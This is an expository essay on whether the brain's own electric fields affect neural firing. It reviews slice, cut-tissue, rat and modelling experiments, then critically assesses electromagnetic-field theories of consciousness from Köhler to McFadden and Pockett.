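The field's effect is larger relative to the noise when averaged across many cells, because the field pushes thousands of neighbours in the same direction. If 10,000 cells each had independent fluctuations of 4 millivolts, their average would fluctuate by only 0.04 millivolts, well below a shared shift of 0.2 millivolts. In practice, neighbouring cells share much of their synaptic input, so their noise averages out less than this. Cells that excite one another can also amplify a shared push, since each extra spike helps bring the others to threshold.

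### Fields applied beside single cells

The simplest test is to put a small electrode next to a cell, block the cell's synapses with drugs and pass a weak alternating current through the electrode. Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues did this in slices of mouse cortex and hippocampus, and of human cortex (*Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity*, 2023). They delivered the current from a pipette 50 micrometres from the cell body and used other pipettes to record the voltage inside the cell and just outside it. They also injected a steady current into the cell to make it fire, then checked whether its spikes clustered at a particular phase of the field. For comparison, they recorded the same cell's spikes before turning on the field and matched them to the phases of the field they applied next.

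The field changed when cells fired but not how often, and it never made a silent cell fire. Spikes clustered even at the weakest setting, which produced a field of about 1–2 V/m, well within the natural range. In silent cells, the field shifted the membrane voltage by about 0.3 millivolts. This shift was about the same in pyramidal cells and two classes of inhibitory cell, and at every frequency from 1 to 100 Hz.

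The classes differed once they were firing. Pyramidal cells followed both slow fields (8 Hz) and fast ones (140 Hz). Inhibitory cells with the protein parvalbumin mainly followed fields of 140 Hz, and those with somatostatin followed fields above about 30 Hz. But the main comparison between classes used the strongest setting, which produced about 23 V/m close to the cell body. Lee and colleagues describe their stimulation as within the physiological range, but this setting is more than four times the usual upper limit of that range. The comparison is therefore more useful for designing stimulators than for understanding how the brain's own field affects each class.

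Some of the same researchers had earlier tested 25 pyramidal cells from rat cortex in the same way. A field of about 0.7 V/m was enough to cluster the spikes at 1 Hz, but at 30 Hz it took about 5.6 V/m. When the electrode was close to four cells at once, all four tended to fire at the same phase even though their synapses were blocked, so a field can synchronize cells without synaptic connections.

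The clustering in the rat cells was reliable but slight. On a scale from 0 (spikes spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all at one phase), it rose from 0.046 in the 0.7 V/m field to 0.145 in a field of nearly 6 V/m. If firing rises and falls smoothly over the cycle, spikes were about 20% more common at the best phase than at the worst in the weaker field, and about 80% more common in the stronger one.

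These experiments come close to the clean intervention on a field described earlier, because the drugs block the synapses. Their main weakness is that the steady injected current brings a cell towards threshold gradually, which is when a small shift matters most. The field might have less influence on a cell receiving thousands of irregular synaptic inputs.

### Feeding a slice's own activity back to it

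The brain's own electric field gets its shape and timing from the neurons it acts on, unlike a field applied through an electrode. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, tried to reproduce this feedback loop in slices of ferret visual cortex. These slices produce a slow oscillation like that of deep sleep. Cells across the tissue alternate between an active "Up" state and a silent "Down" state, usually less than once a second.

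Researchers first applied fields of their own choosing. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, a review of animal studies, reports that steady fields of 0.5–4 V/m sped up the slow oscillation by shortening the Down states. Alternating fields at the natural frequency made the Up states more regular. In a computer model, the effect arose because the field weakly pushed many connected cells at once. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* reports that fields with a waveform recorded earlier from a living brain also strengthened the rhythm.

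Then they connected the slice to a circuit that measured its activity and applied a matching field in real time. If *F* is the slice's own field and the circuit adds *gF*, the cells experience a total field of

*F*ₜₒₜₐₗ = (1 + *g*)*F*.

A positive *g* strengthens the natural field and a negative *g* opposes it. Positive feedback made the cells' activity more synchronised, and negative feedback of the same strength made it less so. The neuroscientist Ole Paulsen told Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* that the negative feedback was the important part, because it "really demonstrates that the endogenous [internally generated] fields are contributing to the synchronization".

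The size of *g* determines whether it demonstrates this. If *g* is between −1 and 0, the circuit cancels part of the natural field, and a loss of synchrony suggests that the missing part had been helping the cells synchronize. If *g* is below −1, the circuit reverses the field, which might disrupt the cells even if the natural field had no effect on them. At exactly −1, the circuit would remove the field. In practice, *g* can't have the same value everywhere, because the applied field is roughly uniform across the slice while the natural field varies from place to place.

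Even so, this is the best evidence that ordinary, non-epileptic activity in cortical tissue can respond to a field that follows the activity's own rhythm. The synapses were working, and the fields that affected the network were within the range found in living animals. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had measured the total field at the cells during negative feedback and found that it shrank towards zero.

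A field's effect on a network also depends on how the field's frequency compares with the network's own. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* (2025) applied alternating fields of 0.3–8 V/m to cortical slices with a slow oscillation, using the full range of strengths and frequencies in 16 of them. Some combinations brought the network into step with the field, while others made its activity less synchronised. So a natural field that affects neurons does not necessarily synchronise them.

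### Waves that travel without synapses

Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio makes a bolder claim, that natural fields can recruit silent neurons as well as adjust the timing of active ones. Durand recounts in *Neural WiFi* that the researchers came to this idea by accident. They had stopped synaptic transmission in hippocampal slices by removing calcium from the surrounding fluid, and noticed that spontaneous activity still spread through the tissue at about 0.1 metres per second, too fast for a chemical to diffuse. Blocking gap junctions, the channels that connect some neighbouring cells directly, didn't stop it either.

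Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, studied a slow wave, similar to sleep activity, in slices of mouse hippocampus. The wave travelled at the same speed with and without chemical synapses and gap junctions. They propose that one group of cells fires and produces an electric field, which makes the next group fire, and so on along the slice. The field itself spreads almost instantly, so the wave's speed would depend on how long each group takes to respond.

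The wave also crossed a complete cut through the slice, which severs axons, synapses and gap junctions, with gaps of up to 400 micrometres. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports a similar result for weaker waves that a laser set off in six hippocampal slices. Waves of 5, 10, 20 and 50 Hz all crossed a cut, at about 0.1 metres per second. A voltage that merely spread through the fluid would have arrived with almost no delay, so the lag suggests that the cells beyond the cut were responding.

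The strongest evidence comes from a device that Durand calls a field clamp. Sensors measure the field in the tissue, and a circuit applies an opposing field to hold the total at zero, much as a voltage clamp holds a membrane's voltage steady. When the researchers used it at one place in the slice, the wave stopped there. Fields of 1–5 V/m could also change the wave's speed, and electrodes that imitated the natural field could start a new wave.

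These results seem to conflict with the earlier arithmetic, because a field of 5 V/m shifts a cell body's voltage by only about 1 millivolt. Such a field could make a cell fire only if it was already within a millivolt or so of its threshold. A wave could then spread if enough cells were that near threshold, with each new spike adding to the field. This is most likely where cells are unusually excitable and lie parallel and close together, as they do in the hippocampus. Removing calcium also makes the results a less reliable guide to normal tissue, since older experiments had shown that low calcium can itself cause seizure-like activity.

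Durand takes the wave's unchanged speed as a sign that fields carry it even when the synapses work. But fields might take over only when the synapses stop working. Cancelling the field in tissue with working synapses is a more informative test, provided that the opposing field doesn't overshoot and silence the cells by itself.

Reviewers of Durand's work were incredulous and kept asking for more controls, which is partly why the cut was made. Some later writers have claimed too much for the results. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) calls the experiments "definitive" and says they proved that ephaptic coupling alone can carry meaningful information in both directions. A wave that crosses the cut shows that activity on one side can set off activity on the other. It would carry information only if different events on one side had different effects on the other, and a single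 repeating wave doesn't show that.

### Two halves of a severed slice

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested whether the natural field of one piece of cortex changes the rhythm of the piece next to it, a more modest effect. They used slices of ferret visual cortex that produced a slow oscillation about once every four seconds. They cut each slice in two with a scalpel, at right angles to the cortical layers, and left the halves side by side, so that each half could keep its own rhythm. After each experiment they lifted the halves out and confirmed that the cut was complete.

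The researchers controlled the rhythm of one half of the slice by puffing tiny amounts of glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, onto it at regular intervals. Each puff set off an Up state. They then varied the interval and watched the untouched half. In one slice, the untouched half produced 0.43 Up states per second at first. This rose to 0.77 when the researchers drove the other half at 0.66 per second, and fell to 0.23 when they slowed it to 0.33. The rhythms never matched exactly, and the untouched half took about 17 seconds on average to adjust.

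The effect was detectable in 10 of 16 slices. Across 15 changes of frequency in those slices, larger changes in the driven half went with larger changes in the other half (*R*² = 0.42). This correlation excludes the six slices with no detectable effect, so it overstates how well one half predicts the other across all slices.

#### Turning one half over

The study's most persuasive control tested whether the field's direction relative to the cells matters, as it should if the field is responsible. A field that brings upright pyramidal cells closer to firing should push inverted ones further away, so the researchers turned one half upside down, with its upper layers next to its neighbour's deep ones. The voltage still spread across the cut, but driving one half no longer changed the rhythm of the other.

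However, the test of the rhythm used only three inverted slices, with five changes of frequency. The effect had also failed to appear in 6 of 16 upright slices. If turning half of a slice over made no difference, all three tests would still fail about 5% of the time, since (6/16)³ ≈ 0.05. Turning the tissue over might also have damaged it or moved the most active layers farther apart.

One might also expect a reversed field to slow the other half's rhythm rather than leave it unchanged, since feedback of the opposite sign did have an effect in Fröhlich and McCormick's experiment. Rebollo and colleagues also simulated two patches of cortex connected only by a field, and reversing the coupling did not change the frequency in the model. They suggest that a push away from threshold isn't amplified the way a push towards it is.

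#### What the Teflon ruled out

The main rival explanation is that potassium or the added glutamate seeped across the cut. Active neurons release potassium, which makes their neighbours more excitable. In five slices, the researchers blocked chemicals by putting a thin piece of Teflon between the halves. The voltage from a glutamate-evoked Up state was still about 9% of its original size 1.5 millimetres away, compared with about 4% when the halves were touching. Chemicals therefore hadn't carried the voltage across.

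But this control tested only how the voltage spread, which was never much in doubt. Rebollo and colleagues don't report repeating the entrainment test with the Teflon in place, so the control doesn't rule out a chemical cause for the change in rhythm. Their other arguments don't rule one out either, because they also concern only the voltage's spread. They found that the voltage fell with distance roughly as 1/*r*², as expected of an electric dipole, and that seizure-like signals crossed the cut at about 390 millimetres per second, far faster than potassium would.

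The untouched half took 17 seconds to adjust its rhythm. Rebollo and colleagues quote a speed of 0.05 to 8 millimetres per second for potassium diffusion, so even at the slowest speed, potassium would travel 0.85 millimetres in that time. The delay therefore can't rule out potassium, and most of the evidence against it comes from the three inverted slices.

Another difficulty is that the field was weak. In the deep layers of the untouched half, 1.5 millimetres from the source, the voltage averaged about 7 microvolts. The electrodes in the upper and deep layers were 0.75 millimetres apart, so even if the upper ones recorded an equal voltage of the opposite sign, the field between the layers would have been about 0.02 V/m. By the earlier formula, a field of that strength would shift a cell body's membrane voltage by 0.004 millivolts. Fröhlich and McCormick's weakest steady field was 25 times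 stronger.

Cells closer to the cut would have been exposed to a stronger field. A dipole's field falls as 1/*r*³, so at half a millimetre from the source it would be 27 times stronger, or about 0.5 V/m. A strip of tissue along the cut could have responded to this field and passed the change on to the rest of its half through ordinary synapses. This rough estimate makes the effect plausible but not certain. Repeating the entrainment test across a Teflon barrier, in upright and inverted slices, would resolve much of the doubt.

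### Cutting the hippocampus in living rats

Brain slices lack blood flow and most of their normal input, so it matters whether anything similar happens in a whole animal. *Epileptic Activity Propagation by Electric Field Coupling* (Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract from Durand's laboratory, describes an experiment on four anaesthetised rats. The researchers injected 4-aminopyridine, a drug that provokes epileptic activity, into one end of the hippocampus and cut across the hippocampus between their recording electrodes.

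Fifty-four percent of the brief epileptic discharges that occur between seizures crossed the cut. Large, short ones were the most likely to cross, as expected if a strong field was responsible. The discharges travelled at about 0.09 metres per second, close to the speed in slices, and the cut didn't slow them. Seizures and theta waves also crossed. When the researchers put an electrically insulating layer into the cut, the spread stopped.

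In a living brain, activity might also bypass a cut by travelling through other regions. The theta evidence is especially doubtful, because cells in the medial septum pace theta and could drive both parts of the hippocampus separately. The insulating layer helps answer this objection, since it wouldn't block a route around the cut. The layer would block chemicals as well as currents, but the discharges probably travel too fast for diffusion to explain them.

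The two experiments with insulators had opposite results, but both can be right to count them as evidence for a field. Rebollo and colleagues found that a voltage spread past Teflon, while Subramanian and colleagues found that activity did not spread past an insulator. Current flows around a small obstacle in a conducting fluid, but a layer that fills the cut forces it to take a much longer path, which weakens the field on the far side. To show that this explains the difference, the researchers would need to measure the field beyond each barrier, and ideally find that activity crossed only where the field there was strong enough.

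The rats were under anaesthesia, and a drug in their hippocampus made neurons far more excitable than usual. The experiment is good evidence that fields can help epileptic activity spread in a living brain. Durand suggests that this could explain why cutting tissue sometimes fails to stop a patient's seizures. The experiment provides little evidence about healthy, awake animals.

### Can one neuron make its neighbour fire?

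Researchers can use a detailed model to estimate how fields affect neurons in normal conditions. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulated pairs of neurons with no synapses or gap junctions between them. Their model solves for the voltages inside the cells, outside them and across their membranes together, so each cell's field can affect the other cell. Most models calculate each cell's activity first and its field afterwards, so the field can't affect the cell.

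Jæger and Tveito placed two pyramidal cells so close that the parts of their axons where spikes begin were 1 micrometre apart. When one cell fired, it changed the voltage outside the other by about 0.2 millivolts, which was not enough to make it fire. To make it fire, they had to reduce the conductivity of the fluid between the cells 50-fold. For Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, a 20-fold reduction was enough. They consider both values outside the range of healthy tissue.

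Timing was much easier to change. With normal conductivity, rapid firing in one pyramidal cell changed the interval between the other's spikes by several milliseconds. Two Purkinje cells that began about 5 milliseconds out of step fired together after about 8 seconds if they were 1 micrometre apart. At 5 micrometres, the gap between their firing times settled at about 1.2 milliseconds, and at 10 micrometres it settled at about 1.8 milliseconds.

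These simulated cells fired without synaptic input. An influence that takes eight seconds to synchronize two cells might never do so if irregular input kept disrupting their timing. The cells also had simplified shapes, and the model kept ion concentrations constant, so it left out effects such as potassium building up in narrow gaps.

The model doesn't refute Durand's account, which depends on the combined field of many cells rather than that of one neighbour. But in both the model and the single-cell experiments, fields too weak to trigger spikes still changed their timing. If natural fields matter in healthy tissue, they are more likely to change spike timing than to make silent cells fire directly, which would need unusually excitable tissue or an unusual structure.

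### From slices to a healthy brain and behaviour

The cerebellum has such a structure, called the pinceau, in which other neurons' axons wrap densely around the place where a Purkinje cell's spikes begin. Current does not easily leave this small space, so activity in the surrounding axons produces a strong local field, which inhibits the Purkinje cell almost at once. Jæger and Tveito describe the pinceau as a notable exception to their findings. They also cite recordings from living animals in which neighbouring Purkinje cells fired within a millisecond of each other, as ephaptic coupling predicts. The pinceau is the clearest case of normal anatomy in which a field has a function, but it is so specialised that it provides little evidence about whether a rhythm spread over several millimetres of cortex affects the cells within it.

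For the cortex, the argument for extending results from slices to healthy animals rests mostly on field strength. Fields of about 1 V/m can shift spike timing, and the healthy brain produces fields of that strength. External currents also shifted spike timing in living monkeys, and *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* found that fields below 0.5 V/m entrained cortical neurons in ferrets. It would be surprising if neurons responded to an external field but not to a natural one of equal strength and similar shape.

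This argument can't establish how much the natural field contributes. When a group of neurons fires together, its neighbours receive a field and a much larger amount of synaptic input at nearly the same moment. The field might reinforce the synapses' effect on timing, oppose it or be too weak to change it noticeably. Rebollo and colleagues' own model predicts that ephaptic coupling changes firing rates by only about 1% when cells fire out of step with one another, as they tend to when an animal is awake.

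They expect a larger effect in deep sleep, when many cells switch between Up and Down states together. In their simulations, a patch of cortex followed its active neighbours more closely when it had six of them, as in the intact cortical sheet, than when it had two, as in a slice. If natural fields influence healthy cortex, slow-wave sleep is the most promising place to look for the effect, followed by the strong theta rhythm of the hippocampus. Gamma is less promising because its fields are small and fast, and the rat cells needed a field almost eight times as strong at 30 Hz as at 1 Hz.

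The slice and cut-tissue experiments could not test behaviour, because they used either isolated tissue or anaesthetised rats. People usually offer indirect evidence instead. tACS can alter performance, but it adds a field to the brain's own and also excites nerves in the skin. Pinotsis and Miller analysed data from monkeys doing a memory task, but they calculated the field from the activity it was supposed to guide. Metal implants, which researchers once used to distort the fields in animals' brains, also disturb the tissue in other ways.

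A shift of a few milliseconds could affect behaviour that depends on timing, as the experiments with light pulses at chosen phases of theta suggest. But those pulses changed the activity of many cells outright, whereas a natural field makes spikes slightly more likely at one phase than another. No one yet knows whether an animal would remember or decide differently without that bias.

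## Theories that place the mind in the electric field

Some theorists claim that the brain's electric field is the mind, or at least what the mind arises from. This is a much larger claim than that the field is one of many influences on when neurons fire. Jones (2013), in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, reviews about seventy years of such theories, including his own, and sorts them partly by how much fields and neurons interact. Someone can hold that experience is a pattern in the field and also that the field never changes what any neuron does, in which case consciousness would have no effect on behavior, as Huxley believed.

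### From Köhler's currents to resonance theory

Wolfgang Köhler was a Gestalt psychologist, one of a school who held that people perceive forms as wholes rather than as sums of separate sensations. In the 1940s he proposed that when someone looks at a shape, electric currents spread through the visual cortex in a matching pattern. In his theory, dense current corresponds to a figure, and a sharp change in current corresponds to its outline. The currents flow through the fluid of the tissue as well as along nerve fibres, so a cut need not stop them. Köhler wrote that these currents determine visual images, but he did not quite say that they are the images. The currents must act on neurons, because otherwise people could not describe or respond to what they see.

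Benjamin Libet, who ran the clock experiment on the wish to move, proposed a "conscious mental field" in the 1990s. It would emerge from the activity of billions of nerve cells, give experience its unity and act back on some of those cells, as when a person wills an action. Libet allowed that it might correlate with the electromagnetic field, but he held that it was not reducible to anything physical and that no instrument could observe it directly. He left unclear how it would act on neurons. Karl Popper, and later Ingemar Lindahl and Peter Århem, suggested that the ordinary electromagnetic field mediates between the mind and the brain by causing neurons already close to threshold to fire. Fields can plausibly do that, but how a non-physical mind would affect the field is as mysterious as how it would affect a neuron.

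Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposes a purely physical theory in which a conscious experience is identical with a certain spatial pattern of local field potentials. She suggests that every conscious pattern has a negative layer near the surface of the cortex and two positive layers below it, separated by a neutral layer. The neutral layer comes from layer 4 of the cortex, where the cells' branches point in all directions and their dipoles cancel. Motor areas have no layer 4, so on her theory they shouldn't produce experience. Pockett cites an experiment in which surgeons stimulated the brains of awake patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex gave them an intention to move, while stimulating the premotor cortex moved their limbs without their noticing. This fits her proposal, but the two areas also have different connections, which could explain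 the result without fields.

Pockett once thought that the field explained how consciousness causes behaviour, but she later rejected this idea. The field patterns she has in mind weaken with the cube of distance and extend only a few millimetres from the cells that produce them, so they don't reach the neurons that drive the muscles. She concludes that conscious experience doesn't directly cause voluntary actions, so her theory doesn't require the field to act on neurons. Part of her evidence is Libet's finding that the readiness potential begins before the reported wish to move. The random-drift model has since made that finding much harder to interpret.

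Johnjoe McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory, set out in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, holds that the brain generates an electromagnetic field, that this field is the seat of consciousness, and that it influences which neurons fire. The theory identifies consciousness with the part of the field that influences motor neurons and so can report its state to the outside world. A stimulus should therefore change the field enough to affect the neurons that direct action if the person notices it, but not otherwise. In *Carving Nature at its Joints*, McFadden (2023) names this influence on firing as a key difference from Pockett's theory, in which the field is causally inactive. If the field had no effect on firing, cemi theory would be false, but Pockett's could still be true. McFadden also predicts that conventional computers will never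 be conscious, because they process information along separate channels rather than in a unified field.

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's General Resonance Theory assumes that all matter has some capacity for consciousness, though in most matter it is extremely rudimentary. Parts that oscillate together can combine into a richer consciousness. They have to influence one another to synchronize, but synapses could in principle provide that influence. In *Fields or firings?*, Hunt and Jones (2023) assign this role to fields, suggesting that oscillating fields make neural circuits oscillate too and so help to unify and guide thought. Their version needs a field that acts on neurons, although they also regard synaptic firing as necessary.

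### Gold, tantalum and mica

Köhler's theory was the first to be tested by interfering with the field. In 1951, Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes put strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts much better than brain tissue, so it should have drawn current away from its usual paths and distorted any pattern the current formed. The monkeys could still perform the visual discriminations they had learned. The researchers concluded that the currents of field theory were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

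Roger Sperry's laboratory followed with experiments on cats in 1955. Sperry, Miner and Myers made many cuts beneath the surface of the visual cortex, which severed nerve fibres running sideways through it, and implanted tantalum wires, which should have diverted currents. In a companion experiment, Sperry and Miner inserted plates of mica, an electrical insulator that should have blocked currents. When tested, the cats could still tell visual patterns apart.

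Lashley had no theoretical reason to want this result. Berlucchi and Marzi (2024) report in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* that Lashley had found the Gestalt field theory acceptable beforehand, whereas Sperry, who believed in specific connections between neurons, had not.

The experiments count heavily against Köhler's version. If the shape a monkey sees is a copy of the shape of a current, an implant that distorts the current should also distort what the monkey sees. Monkeys and cats can't report such a distortion, and a mild one might not impair an easy discrimination. But if perceived shape depends so directly on current, the implants should have impaired fine discriminations, and they did not.

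### Would the implants have changed the relevant field?

Libet and Pockett both replied that a field could have arched over the obstacles. Jones accepts this and calls the experiments flawed. But a field that arches over a plate has a different shape from one that passes through the tissue. The reply therefore suits a theory in which only the broad strength of the field matters, but is a poor defence of any theory in which the exact spatial pattern is the experience.

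Pockett adds that Lashley and Sperry disproved Köhler's hypothetical currents, not her local field potentials, which certainly exist. The distinction is fair, but metal and mica would alter local field potentials too. She also predicts that cancelling the field in even one small region of a conscious pattern would disrupt the experience, so she needs to explain why the foil, pins and plates had so little effect.

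In *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, MacIver (2022) gives a different reply. He argues that current spreads mainly inwards, because it meets less resistance in the brain than in the skull, and that the strongest fields therefore overlap near the brain's centre, where a shield on the surface would hardly alter them. This argument applies better to some of the gold foil than to the pins, wires and plates, which were inside the cortex. It also conflicts with the way fields weaken with distance, because even if current spreads easily through the brain, the field from a patch of cortex is strongest next to the cells that produce it. MacIver notes that deep electrodes often record signals as large as those at the surface, but deep structures generate fields of their own, so these signals don't show that fields from the cortex converge on the centre.

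In *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, Hunt and MacIver drop the idea that the relevant fields point inwards. They argue that Lashley failed to disrupt the field because quasi-static fields permeate the whole tissue. A few implants couldn't abolish such a field, but a conductor or an insulator must alter it nearby, because the field depends on how well each part of the tissue conducts as well as on the currents.

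How far the change extends depends on the implant. For a long, thin wire of radius *a* lying across a uniform field *E*, the disturbance Δ*E* at a distance *r* from the wire's centre is

Δ*E* / *E* = (*a* / *r*)²,

whether the wire conducts perfectly or not at all. A wire 0.2 millimetres thick would change the field by only 4% half a millimetre from its centre. A conducting pin that lies along the field can disturb it over roughly the pin's own length, but only if current passes freely between metal and tissue. Slow currents don't, because charge builds up on the metal's surface and opposes them. The pins and wires may therefore have left most of the visual cortex with a nearly normal field. Broad strips and plates are a better test, since an obstacle lying across the field disturbs it over a distance similar to its width.

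The experiments show that an animal can recognise patterns while foreign objects distort the field in parts of its visual cortex. The replies are partly right, because the experiments don't show that ephaptic coupling is absent or that the brain's field as a whole is unimportant. To reconcile a field theory with this result, a theorist has to say which features of the field matter and show that the implants left them intact. Measuring the field on both sides of a mica plate would have helped more than any of the replies, and researchers could still do it.

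### MRI scanners, power lines and phones

People can talk on a phone or lie in an MRI scanner without losing their train of thought, which seems odd if the mind is an electromagnetic field. According to Jones, McFadden answers that outside fields seldom enter the brain with the right properties, such as strength and frequency, to influence the mind. The voltage must also vary along the neuron, as in the slice experiments.

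Simple physics supports much of this answer. The head conducts electricity, so charges on its surface rearrange themselves and cancel most of a slow outside field. For a conducting ball in a field that alternates *f* times a second, the field inside is about

*E*ᵢₙ = (6π*f*ε₀ / *σ*) *E*ₒᵤₜ,

where *σ* is the conductivity of the ball and ε₀ is the electric constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. At 50 Hz, with a typical tissue conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the inside field is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the outside one. A field of 5,000 V/m beneath a power line would then leave about 0.00014 V/m in the brain. A standing body concentrates the field, so the true value is higher, but it's still far below the 1 V/m or so that natural fields reach.

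MRI scanners have little effect on neurons for different reasons. The main magnet's field is steady, so it induces no electric field in a head that keeps still. The coils that build up the image switch on and off rapidly and can induce a field of around 1 V/m, similar to the brain's own. But this field reverses roughly a thousand times a second, and a neuron's membrane takes several milliseconds to charge, so the effects on the membrane mostly cancel. The same applies to phones, which use frequencies about a million times higher.

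MacIver cites the dizziness people feel near strong magnets, such as those in scanners, as evidence that fields that reach deep into the brain affect the mind. However, one of the studies he cites calculates how the magnet pushes on currents in the fluid of the inner ear. This push would make someone dizzy even if the mind had nothing to do with fields. He also points to transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil on the scalp delivers strong magnetic pulses. These pulses act mainly on cortex near the surface, so they are awkward evidence for a mind located in fields at the centre.

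McFadden's answer explains why everyday fields don't affect neurons. That is enough for cemi theory, which holds that the conscious part of the field is the part that affects them. Pockett needs a further argument, because she identifies experience with the field's pattern itself, whether or not any neuron responds to it. She argues that everyday outside fields have no fine spatial pattern, so the brain's pattern rides on them "like a boat on an ocean". This is a reasonable defence, because fields from distant machines vary little over the 1–3 millimetres that she thinks relevant, and adding a nearly uniform field barely changes the differences between places.

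tACS is a harder case for McFadden, because experimenters choose its frequency to match the brain's rhythms and it can shift the timing of spikes. If the field is consciousness, one might expect people to notice. What they mostly report is tingling skin, or flickers of light when the current reaches the eyes. McFadden could reply that the current is too weak, or that its smooth field doesn't resemble a thought. To make that reply testable, he would have to state in advance which strength and shape should change experience, and how.

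### Libet's isolated slab

Libet proposed testing his theory on patients who needed a piece of sensory cortex removed. Before taking it out, surgeons would cut its connections to the surrounding cortex but leave it alive and in place. They would then stimulate it electrically and ask the patient, who would be awake, whether they felt anything. Libet predicted that they would, because in his theory the conscious mental field arises from the cortex as a whole and doesn't depend on nerve fibres to bring its parts together. Jones, who ties unified experience to strong fields running continuously along connected circuits, thinks his own theory predicts that the patient would feel nothing.

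The experiment remains a proposal, and a report of a sensation would be hard to interpret. The stimulating current could leak across the cut and excite connected neurons directly. Surgeons could check for this by silencing the slab's cells with a drug and repeating the stimulation. If the patient still felt something, the slab's activity wasn't responsible. But even without a leak, the slab's field might make cells across the cut fire, as seems to happen in slices of hippocampus. Those cells could then produce the sensation through ordinary synapses. This would demonstrate ephaptic coupling in a person, but it would leave open whether experience resides in the field or in the neurons the field excited.

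If the patient reported feeling nothing, that would be a problem for Libet's theory, provided the slab was healthy enough to respond normally. Libet could hardly reply that the slab had contributed an experience the patient could not report, because his field is supposed to influence what people say and do.

Pockett suggests a way to test whether the field itself is the sensation. A clamp would measure the local field potential in a patch of sensory cortex and inject current to cancel it, while the synapses kept working. Patients could say whether a sensation, such as chronic pain, had disappeared. If it had, she thinks the simplest explanation would be that the field was the sensation.

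Yet a patient's report comes from neurons that control speech. If clamping the field left every neuron firing as before, the patient would still say "it hurts", even if the pain had gone. If the patient stopped saying so, some neurons must have fired differently, and a theorist who places pain in neural activity could say that this change ended the pain. Pockett expects the synapses to keep working because most of their receptor channels don't respond to voltage. But the channels that start a spike do, so the clamp might well alter firing.

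Jones notes that Pockett allows for fields to act back on the neurons that generate them. If they do, her test could change what people report, but neural activity could still explain the change. The clamp could show that the field affects what people perceive and report, which would be a major discovery. It couldn't show that the experience is the field rather than the neural activity the field influences. The implant experiments can't refute a theory in which the field has no effect on behavior, because a cat might lose all visual experience and still choose the right pattern.

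### From influence to identity

Hunt and Jones argue that if the brain's own fields had no effects, applying outside fields wouldn't change consciousness. They note that various kinds of brain stimulation do change it. However, transcranial magnetic stimulation typically induces around 100 V/m, far more than natural fields reach, and electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation also act strongly on nearby axons. These techniques show that neurons respond to strong fields, but not that the brain's own weaker fields affect them.

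Hunt and Jones also argue that causes in physics generally run both ways, so it would be unnatural for neurons to produce a field that never affects them. This is true, but it is also true of the steam-whistle, and it doesn't establish how large the return effect is. Christof Koch, whose laboratory helped show that fields can shift spike timing, told Hunt in 2020 that the role of ephaptic coupling in the human brain was unknown. He compared brain waves to heart sounds, which help doctors make a diagnosis although there is no evidence that the body uses them.

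Even if natural fields do shift spikes in healthy people, that would not show that the mind is in the field. Many other physical conditions in the brain, such as its temperature and the concentration of potassium outside its cells, would also shift spikes, and few people would identify the mind with those. Field theorists need another reason to single out the field, and they usually cite the binding problem.

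#### The binding argument

When someone sees a red square moving to the left, partly separate circuits process its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees a single object. Hunt and Jones argue that neurons can't account for this. The brain has no place where all the visual circuits converge, and it couldn't have a dedicated detector for every possible scene. Few if any synapses link the colour and shape circuits, and feedback from higher areas doesn't seem precise enough to match colour to shape point by point. Synchronised firing doesn't always accompany this binding of features either. An electric field is continuous and reaches across circuits that aren't linked by synapses, and Hunt and Jones argue that it combines the information in those circuits into a single experience.

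McFadden distinguishes two kinds of integration. A university admissions office combines exam results, references and a letter step by step into one decision, but the decision doesn't physically contain those documents. He thinks neurons and conventional computers integrate information only in this way. He argues that in the field, all the information is present together in a single physical thing.

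The field is continuous, but this doesn't put all the information in one place. The voltage at any point is the sum of contributions from many cells. If a colour circuit contributes 3 microvolts and a shape circuit contributes 2, the voltage is 5 microvolts, but it would also be 5 if they contributed 1 and 4. To recover the colour and the shape, something would have to compare the field at many points. A collection of neurons poses the same problem. Calling the whole field one object doesn't solve it, because we could equally call the whole network of neurons one object.

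Another problem with continuity is that the electromagnetic field doesn't stop at the skull. If continuity were enough to unify experience, two people sitting side by side should share an experience. Pockett can answer that conscious patterns fade within millimetres, but then they also fade between one part of a brain and another. If a small patch of cortex produces 1 V/m at a distance of 1 millimetre, a field that weakens with the cube of distance falls to about 0.00004 V/m at 3 centimetres. Areas that specialise in colour and in motion can be that far apart. Jones similarly objects that Pockett doesn't explain how such local fields unify experience across a whole brain. Hunt and Jones suggest that neighbouring circuits join where their local fields touch. This might work for circuits that share a map, but distant areas would still need nerve fibres to connect them.

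Patients with a severed corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that links the brain's two halves, illustrate a problem for field theories. Sperry's work with such patients showed that each hemisphere can have abilities of its own and often can't report what the other has seen, even though the hemispheres remain next to each other and their fields still meet along the midline. Libet accepted that his conscious field wouldn't cross between separated hemispheres, but he never made clear why it should cross a cut around a slab of cortex and not a cut between the hemispheres.

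#### Synchrony and strong fields

McFadden also argues from evidence that awareness goes with synchronised firing. He describes experiments by Wolf Singer's group in which neurons responding to a faint stimulus fired at the same rate whether or not monkeys noticed it, but fired together only when the monkeys noticed it. Synchrony greatly strengthens the field. If 10,000 equally placed cells each contribute one unit, the total is 10,000 units when they fire in step, but typically only about 100 (the square root of 10,000) when their timing is random. McFadden concludes that the simplest explanation is that the field is awareness.

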